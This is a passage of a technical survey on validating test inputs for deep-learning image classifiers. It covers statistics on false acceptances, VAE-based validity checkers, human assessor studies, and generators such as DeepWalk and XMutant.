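The tester should also state the denominator of the percentage. The chosen setting accepts 6 of the 132 bad mutants, or 4.5%, and those 6 make up 2.6% of all the mutants it accepts. The second figure is more useful to a developer about to read the failure reports.

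### What 98 out of 100 can establish

If people accept 98 mutants in a random sample of 100, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true share of good mutants runs from about 93% to 99.8%, so the share of bad mutants could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. A sample of 100 would contain 98 or more good mutants only about 2.5% of the time if the true share were 93%, and 98 or fewer about 2.5% of the time if it were 99.8%.

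A larger sample narrows the interval. If 980 of 1,000 sampled mutants are good, the interval runs from 96.9% to 98.8%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of mutants are bad, a tester needs a sample of about 300 with no bad ones.

More opinions on the same mutants don't narrow it in this way. Having five people judge each of 100 mutants makes each verdict more reliable, but the sample is still 100 mutants. Mutants of the same seed also tend to succeed or fail together, so 100 mutants made from five seeds give less information than 100 mutants made from 100 seeds.

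In the invented calibration, 6 false acceptances in 231 give an interval from about 1% to 5.6%, so the true rate could exceed the 5% target. The tester also used the same labels to pick the best of nine settings, which favours a setting that did well by chance. A fresh run with the chosen thresholds and new labels would be a fair check. If 10 of 400 new failures were false acceptances, the whole interval would lie below 5%.

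### Sample the failures, not the mutants

The calibration used only failures because a sample of all mutants can give a much rosier picture. Let v be the share of all mutants that keep their label, e the network's error rate on those, and c the share of the other mutants on which the network's answer differs from the seed's label. The share of reported failures that are real is then

v × e / (v × e + (1 − v) × c)

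With v at 98% and c at 50%, as in the invented DeepHunter run of 10,000 mutants, the result depends heavily on how good the network is:

| Network's error rate on label-preserving mutants | Share of reported failures that are real |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

As a network becomes more accurate, real errors make up a smaller share of its reported failures. For a network with a 1% error rate, 99.9% of all mutants would have to keep their label for 95% of the reported failures to be real. DeepHunter's 98% would fall well short of that, even if it held for every run. Xie and colleagues warn that very large changes make the problem worse.

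A random sample of mutants also contains hardly any failures. In the 1% case, the network fails on about 2 mutants in 100, so labelling 100 random mutants teaches the tester almost nothing about the failures. The tester should sample mainly from the failures, with a smaller sample from the passes to catch mutants that have become another digit while the network still gives the old answer.

### One calibration for each dataset and transformation

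Hu and colleagues chose a perceptual score partly to make different transformations comparable, but their accuracy limits (t_c) on ImageNet still range from 0.48 for colour jitter to 0.98 for defocus blur. A single limit of 0.48 would reject most of the blurred pictures that people can recognise, and one of 0.98 would accept colour changes that mislead people. The limits also vary between datasets: for JPEG compression, the limit is 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, whose tiny pictures are already blurry before they are altered.

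Pixel norms need separate limits even more, because they ignore the pattern of a change. Even the noises that Shen groups as similar can't share limits. Black and white specks change a few pixels drastically, so whether they pass depends on alpha, while Gaussian noise changes nearly every pixel and so depends on beta. People may find the two about equally disruptive at the same VIF, but alpha and beta would still need separate calibrations.

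If a transformation changes almost every pixel, as brightness does on photographs, alpha has no effect, so the tester needs to calibrate only beta and can collect fewer labels. For rotation and other movements, neither norm helps, so the tester should vary the angle or distance directly and ask people at what point the label no longer applies.

Hu and colleagues estimate the human effort at 1,000 seconds per transformation (5,000 answers at 0.2 seconds each), compared with 600,000 seconds to label a typical training set. Their estimate includes only the time the picture is on the screen. Shen and colleagues report 5.55 hours for 2,000 images with five participants per image, or two seconds per answer. At that rate, the 3,000 answers in the invented calibration would take 100 minutes. Eight transformations on three datasets would need 24 such calibrations, or 40 hours, not counting the time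 to recruit participants, screen out careless answers or check the chosen settings on fresh mutants.

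## Auditing generated tests: human assessors and learned validity checkers

Setting limits from human performance, as Hu and colleagues do, takes hours of labelling for each transformation and dataset. Learned validity checkers are meant to save that work. Developers train a second network on the classifier's training images, and it rejects mutants that look unlike those images. When researchers first used such a checker to audit test generators, it rejected a large share of the tests, but human assessors later accepted most of the tests they saw from two of the same generators.

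### How a generative model scores an image

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list. A VAE trained only on handwritten digits rebuilds digits well and most other pictures badly. The checker scores a test image in four steps:

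1. The encoder turns the image into a range of plausible short lists, and the program picks one at random.
2. For every pixel, the decoder gives an expected value μ and a spread σ.
3. The program calculates how probable the image's actual pixel values are, given those numbers. This is the reconstruction probability.
4. If the probability is below a threshold, the checker rejects the image as invalid.

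To set the threshold, Dola and colleagues used images from other datasets as examples of invalid inputs. They used clothing images from Fashion-MNIST for MNIST digits, and CIFAR-10 images for SVHN, a collection of house numbers cut from street photographs. They tried many thresholds and kept the one with the best F-measure, a score that balances wrong rejections against wrong acceptances. On MNIST, the chosen threshold rejected 0.3% of the real digits and accepted 1.42% of the clothing images. On SVHN, the corresponding rates were 2.4% and 6.19%.

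This score can fall sharply after a change that people hardly see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the decoder gives a background pixel a normal distribution with mean 0 (black) and a standard deviation of 5 levels. A pixel value of x then lowers the log probability by x²/(2 × 5²). Brightening one pixel by one level lowers it by 0.02, but brightening 600 background pixels by one level, a change with an L-infinity norm of 1, lowers it by 12 and makes the image about 160,000 times less probable.

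### The audit and the inflated coverage

Dola and colleagues audited DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic on four networks that classify digits and four that classify house numbers. DeepXplore and DLFuzz started from 500 seeds per dataset, while DeepConcolic started from a single seed and had a 12-hour limit. On average, the VAE rejected 42% of the tests as invalid.

The VAE's rejection rate varied with the kind of change. DeepXplore can cover part of a digit with a small patch, alter scattered squares, or change the lighting. The VAE rejected over 90% of the digits with a patch and under 1% of those with altered squares. For lighting changes, it rejected 94% and 63% on two of the digit networks and under 1% on the other two. It rejected everything DeepConcolic produced.

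Invalid tests also distort neuron coverage, here the share of neurons that the tests activate. In ordinary software, invalid input mostly runs the code that handles errors, so it adds little coverage of the main program. A neural network has no separate part for errors, and a meaningless image activates the same neurons as a real one. In one example, 100 accepted tests from DeepXplore activated 36 of the 52 neurons in a small digit network. Adding 100 rejected tests raised the total to 42. A tester who relies on coverage would conclude that the second set had made the testing more thorough. (Another 100 accepted tests might have raised the total too, but the paper doesn't make that comparison.)

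The rejected tests covered at least as much as the accepted ones in 72% of comparisons across all networks, tools and four coverage measures. This figure exaggerates the effect because DeepConcolic, which supplies a third of the comparisons, had no accepted tests, so its rejected tests could not cover less. The more cautious finding is that rejected tests raised total coverage by more than 10% in a quarter of cases.

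Dola and colleagues then repeated the audit with PixelCNN++, a generative model that calculates an image's probability directly. Its F-measure on digits and clothes was 0.99, the same as the VAE's, yet the two models disagreed completely about some of the generated tests:

| Tests from DLFuzz | Rejected by the VAE | Rejected by PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, three networks | 36% to 46% | 100% |
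| Digits, fourth network | under 1% | 100% |
| House numbers | 9% to 20% | over 60% |

Learning to tell digits from shirts evidently prepares a checker poorly for judging digits with faint noise. The 42% is therefore one checker's result on these tests, and nobody had yet asked people whether they could read the digits.

### What 220 assessors saw

Riccio and Tonella asked human assessors to judge the validity of tests from five generators, which alter images in different ways. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the numbers inside a generative model, which then produces a new image. DeepJanus converts a digit into curves, moves the points that control them, and converts the result back into pixels.

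Each tool produced 100 failing images from the digit 5 in MNIST and another 100 from the digit 5 in SVHN. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 from ImageNet pictures of pizza. The researchers recruited 220 assessors through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each image to two of them. For digits, an assessor chose one of the ten digits or an option for images that did not show a digit. For pizza, the choices were the original class, the class the network had assigned, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects". Each survey included one easy image to check attention. If the two assessors disagreed about whether an image was valid, the researchers left it out.

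The first three numeric columns show the share of images judged valid. The last shows how many of the images that people judged valid still had the seed's label. DAIV is the VAE checker by Dola and colleagues. SelfOracle is another VAE checker that doesn't need examples of invalid images. It measures how badly the VAE reconstructs ordinary training images and sets its threshold so that only a chosen fraction of them, here 0.01%, would fail.

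| Images | Generator | DAIV | SelfOracle | People | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 97% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 90% | 100% | 99% | 54% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% |
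| SVHN | Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 81% | 46% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100% | 100% | 90% | 94% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 60% | 83% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

DLFuzz makes the smallest pixel changes, and people accepted at least 96% of its images in every dataset. On MNIST, this independently supports the finding of Guo and colleagues, who had inspected the failures that DLFuzz, their own tool, produced and found no changed labels. People accepted a smaller share of DeepXplore's images because it changes pixels more aggressively. Its light setting turned some digits almost entirely white or black.

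Riccio and Tonella recommend that pixel-changing tools stop mutating an input once it is too far from its original seed, measured for instance by Euclidean distance. They warn that changes can still add up when only single steps are limited. MindArmour has this weakness because it compares each mutant with its parent. But none of the five tools in the study used DeepHunter's rule, so the study supports keeping pixel changes small without supporting any particular threshold.

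The results on house numbers complicate this advice. Only half of DLFuzz's valid images kept their label, compared with 79% of DeepXplore's, whose changes were cruder, so small changes alone didn't protect the label. SVHN pictures are blurry and sometimes include parts of neighbouring digits, so some seeds may have been hard to read from the start. Slight noise may fool a network most easily on those seeds. A control group labelling the unaltered seeds would have settled this, but the paper doesn't report one. The assessors also disagreed about the validity of roughly a quarter to a third of each tool's house-number images, and the researchers dropped the disputed ones.

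### How often the checkers agreed with people

Riccio and Tonella report that the checkers matched human verdicts on validity 78% of the time and call this a good match. To see how good, it helps to compare them with a checker that simply accepts every image. Its agreement with people equals the share of images that people found valid. The last row below averages that share over the generators, as the paper does for the two real checkers:

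| Checker | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 67% | 70% | 87% |
| SelfOracle | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| Accept every image | 96% | 81% | 87% |

Neither checker beat it on any dataset. On ImageNet, both accepted every image, so all three rows are necessarily equal. (SelfOracle's 83% may also be slightly too high. The paper says in one place that it accepted 85% of DLFuzz's digits and in another that it accepted all 99 on which the assessors agreed.)

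Overall agreement is a poor guide when most images are valid, so the images that people rejected matter more. People rejected 19 images on MNIST, and both checkers accepted them all. Eighteen came from DeepXplore, and a VAE can probably rebuild a nearly black picture easily. On ImageNet, people rejected six images, four from Sinvad and two from DeepXplore, and both checkers accepted these too. Riccio and Tonella explain that ImageNet is so varied that a VAE learns to rebuild almost any texture, even when the whole image is a jumble.

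The checkers caught invalid images only on SVHN. People rejected 70 of the house-number images, of which DAIV rejected 40 and SelfOracle 29. Most of the 40 and all of the 29 were black-and-white drawings from DeepJanus. Both checkers also rejected all 46 DeepJanus drawings that people could read, so they were evidently reacting to the missing colour.

Given these results, many of the tests that the audit by Dola and colleagues labelled "invalid" were probably valid under Riccio and Tonella's definition. DAIV rejected most of DLFuzz's MNIST digits in this study too, but the human assessors accepted all of those on which they agreed. DeepXplore's nearly blank images were invalid by any standard, but a network still computes activations for them, so they can count toward coverage.

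### DeepWalk: moving along a learned manifold

A checker discards invalid mutants after a fuzzer has made them. *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing*, by Yuan, Pang and Wang, presents DeepWalk, which is designed to avoid making them. It relies on the idea that realistic pictures fill only a thin, curved region, called a manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. For example, an image of a handwritten "1" has 784 pixels, but the digit's length and angle describe most of it, and changing the angle gives another "1".

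DeepWalk learns its manifolds with a generative adversarial network (GAN). One part, the generator, turns a list of 120 numbers into an image, and a second part tries to tell the generated images from real ones. After training on the classifier's data, DeepWalk mutates a seed as follows:

1. Search for the 120 numbers from which the generator draws an image closest to the seed.
2. Change these numbers, using directions that exposed new behaviour in earlier rounds or a random new position.
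3. Discard the new position if it is too sensitive, meaning that a tiny further change in the numbers would alter the image a great deal.
4. Draw the image, test the network with it, and keep the position if it improves the chosen measure of testing.

In a model of Border Collie photographs, one number roughly controls whether the dog faces left or right, and another whether it stands or lies down. A limit on pixel changes would rule out almost any mutant made by changing these numbers.

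The word "provably" in the title covers less than it may suggest. Yuan and colleagues define validity α as the share of generated images that lie on the manifolds of the original data. Their first result is an upper bound on α for a single generator that covers K separate manifolds, such as one for each class:

α ≤ 1 / exp(r²/2 + r√(2 ln K)), with r = D/(2L)

Here D is the smallest distance between two manifolds, and L limits how fast the generator's output can change. They argue that for ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the bound makes validity negligible. But the bound depends at least as much on r. If r is 1, it falls from 7% with 10 classes to 1.5% with 1,000. If r is 0.1, it only falls from 80% to 69%, so a generator could still do well with 1,000 classes if r were small.

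DeepWalk avoids this ceiling by giving the generator separate settings for each class, so K is close to 1. But a higher ceiling does not guarantee that the images underneath it are valid. That is the purpose of the second result, which concerns step 3. If a tool removes the most sensitive fraction τ of its images, then validity rises to

(α − τ + p) / (1 − τ)

where p is the fraction of all images that were both removed and off the manifold. The new value is always higher than α, provided that sensitive images are off the manifold more often than average, which Yuan and colleagues take from earlier work.

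The guaranteed gain in validity can be tiny. Suppose 90% of 1,000 images are valid and DeepWalk removes 10, six of them invalid. Validity rises to 90.5%, and even if all ten were invalid, it would reach only 90.9%. In the experiments, DeepWalk removed less than 1% of its images. Yuan and colleagues took this as a sign that validity was already high, but the theorem doesn't establish what it was before the removal.

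The proof also concerns the manifold, and its link to human labels depends on Yuan and colleagues' assumption that images of one class form a connected region, separate from every other class. Handwritten digits fit this assumption poorly, since a 4 can turn into a 9 by small steps and some shapes in between could be either. The GAN also only approximates the manifold. If its setting for "5" sometimes produces an image that people read as a 6, the proof doesn't rule out DeepWalk using that image as a 5.

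### DeepWalk against DeepHunter and TensorFuzz

Yuan and colleagues ran DeepHunter with alpha at 0.02 and beta at 0.2, which they call its default setting. This suggests that MindArmour's two constants came from DeepHunter's code. They ran TensorFuzz with its usual L-infinity cap of 0.4. All tools had the same seeds and number of hours, but DeepWalk first needed two hours to train its GAN on CIFAR-10 and a day to train it on 100 classes of ImageNet.

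DeepHunter's rule limits how much a pixel's value can change but doesn't check that the new value is valid, so a white pixel can rise from 255 to 305 and pass. In the comparison, without an explicit range check, 77% of DeepHunter's ImageNet mutants and 54% of TensorFuzz's contained values outside the range from 0 to 255. DeepWalk produced no out-of-range values because it never changes pixels directly.

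These images strongly affected the failure counts. The following figures are for one CIFAR-10 network, ResNet-50, with all tools using the same measure of how widely the network's outputs spread:

| Tool | All failures | After removing images with impossible values |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | 21,675 | 21,675 |
| DeepHunter | 18,371 | 7,446 |
| TensorFuzz | 2,726 | 1,879 |

Removing those images increases DeepWalk's lead over DeepHunter from 18% to nearly threefold. But a tester can clip values above 255 to 255, as image software does when it saves a file, and many of the clipped images might still make the network fail. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that clipping solves the problem for photographs, but they discarded the images, so the fair margin probably lies between those in the two columns.

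DeepWalk also scored higher than the older tools on most coverage measures. On the two that count neurons pushed beyond the range seen in training, the older tools scored zero after the impossible images were removed, while DeepWalk scored between 2% and 8%. DeepWalk may have found new and legitimate images, but coverage can't confirm this because Dola and colleagues showed that rejected images can raise the same measures. Yuan and colleagues assessed image quality with automatic similarity scores rather than human assessors, so the share of DeepWalk's failures that kept their label remains unknown.

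### XMutant: a checker accepts 95%, people keep 70%

*XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) reports results from human assessors, which DeepWalk lacks, but for a different generator. Like DeepJanus, XMutant turns a digit into curves and moves their control points. DeepJanus chooses the point and direction at random, whereas XMutant first computes a heatmap of the pixels that most influence the network's answer, then moves a nearby point towards the hottest area. After 100 rounds, XMutant's best version had made the network fail on 44% of nearly 2,000 digits, compared with 6% for DeepJanus. After 1,000 rounds, the figures were 99% and 70%.

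Chen and colleagues checked 200 failing digits with SelfOracle and with ten human assessors, who chose a digit or said they couldn't recognise one. SelfOracle accepted about 95% as valid. The assessors found about 90% valid, but only about 70% still showed the original digit. So roughly three in ten reported failures were false alarms, and SelfOracle could not have identified most of them because it doesn't check labels.

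Chen and colleagues also compare XMutant with DLFuzz, but without human assessors. They measure how closely the failing images resemble real digits in the features computed by another network, VGG16. XMutant scored better, and they conclude that pixel methods guided by gradients produce only "corrupted inputs". That is hard to reconcile with the earlier human study, which Vincenzo Riccio, one of the XMutant researchers, also worked on. In that study, 99% of DLFuzz's valid MNIST digits kept their label. It used only the digit 5, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they are no reason to prefer XMutant if the aim is few false alarms. XMutant's advantage is that it tests new digit shapes, which DLFuzz cannot produce by adding noise.

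### Rare images, changed labels and training costs

A learned validity checker may reject the unusual images that a tester most needs. A digit on a slightly grey background, for example, is ordinary on a scanned form but unlike anything in MNIST. If the checker discards it, the test covers only conditions already in the training data, and the tester learns little about how the network performs under others.

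Dola and colleagues reply that a classifier can only be expected to be accurate on data like its training data, so a failure elsewhere is no surprise. They suggest putting the same checker in front of the classifier in the finished product, where it would reject unfamiliar images with an error message. Testers would then test the classifier only on images that the checker accepts, and test the checker separately on a wider range. This is consistent, but it moves the problem into the product, since a system built with DAIV would reject many digits that people can easily read. Riccio and Tonella propose a milder remedy, training checkers on images with imperceptible noise so that they learn to ignore it.

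Changed labels are harder to deal with. On house numbers, Sinvad's images always passed both checkers, DAIV and SelfOracle. People judged 90% of the images valid, but only 9% of those valid images still showed a 5. A stricter threshold would not help, because any well-formed digit resembles the training data. The best defence of these checkers is that they were built to judge validity, and a tester should check the label by other means. Riccio and Tonella accept this division and ask developers to build a label check into the generators. A pixel limit is a crude label check because it compares the mutant with its seed, which neither checker does.

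Checkers also need training for each new kind of image. DAIV also needs a second dataset, made up of invalid images, to set its threshold, and a poor choice makes the threshold unreliable. For ImageNet, Riccio and Tonella used photographs of celebrities, which shared so many features with ImageNet that no threshold separated the two. Similarly, Dola and colleagues avoided CIFAR-10 as a subject because a VAE trained on it can give pictures of house numbers a higher probability than its own training images.

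Developers already have the images needed to train the checker, and they train it only once. It can also save time later. Dola and colleagues added the VAE's score to the objective that DeepXplore maximises, which steered the search towards probable images. The average time to find an accepted test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes, and the number of accepted tests on digits rose 5.6-fold. However, the same VAE guided the search and judged the results. As with searches under an LPIPS limit, this favours images that the VAE scores too highly. Neither PixelCNN++ nor people checked the new tests.

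### Checkers that learn from people, and newer generators

*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) instead trains a checker that combines several image measures, including VIF and a VAE's reconstruction error. It uses active learning, in which people label the examples a program selects as most likely to improve the checker. The paper reports that the combination clearly beats VIF or reconstruction error alone. Because people's labels determine what counts as valid, the checker can learn that a grey background is harmless. It still needs new labels for new kinds of image, much like the calibration of alpha and beta.

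Large pretrained models may reduce the amount of data a developer needs to generate test images. Yuan and colleagues rejected diffusion models, which create pictures by gradually removing noise, because training one takes billions of images, and a developer with that many could test with them directly. That argument doesn't apply to a model that someone else has already trained. *RBT4DNN* (2025) builds on one such model, FLUX.1-dev, to produce test images that match stated requirements. Its researchers had no exact way to check whether an image met the requirement, so several of them independently assessed random samples from every generative model they used.

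A language model can also act as the judge. Chen and colleagues asked a small version of ChatGPT to label altered film reviews "positive", "negative" or "invalid", and averaged five answers for each text. The model judged more than 89% of XMutant's reviews valid and more than 75% unchanged in sentiment. Unlike a VAE, such a judge checks the label as well as validity. But the experiment involved only text, and the researchers cite other studies for the model's reliability instead of comparing its answers with people's. For images, a vision-language model would have to classify the mutant correctly, a difficulty Tramèr and colleagues identified for any measure aligned with human labels.

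*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* describes human inspection as usual practice alongside automatic scores, although most studies in the field still rank tools by the number of failures they find. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* shows how a generator can reduce the work of inspection. Its two assessors judged images without knowing which method or setting had produced them. When the generator adjusted its restriction for each seed instead of using one setting, it produced 15 accepted MNIST failures from 161 seeds, or about 11 seeds per failure, compared with 42 seeds per failure without any restriction.
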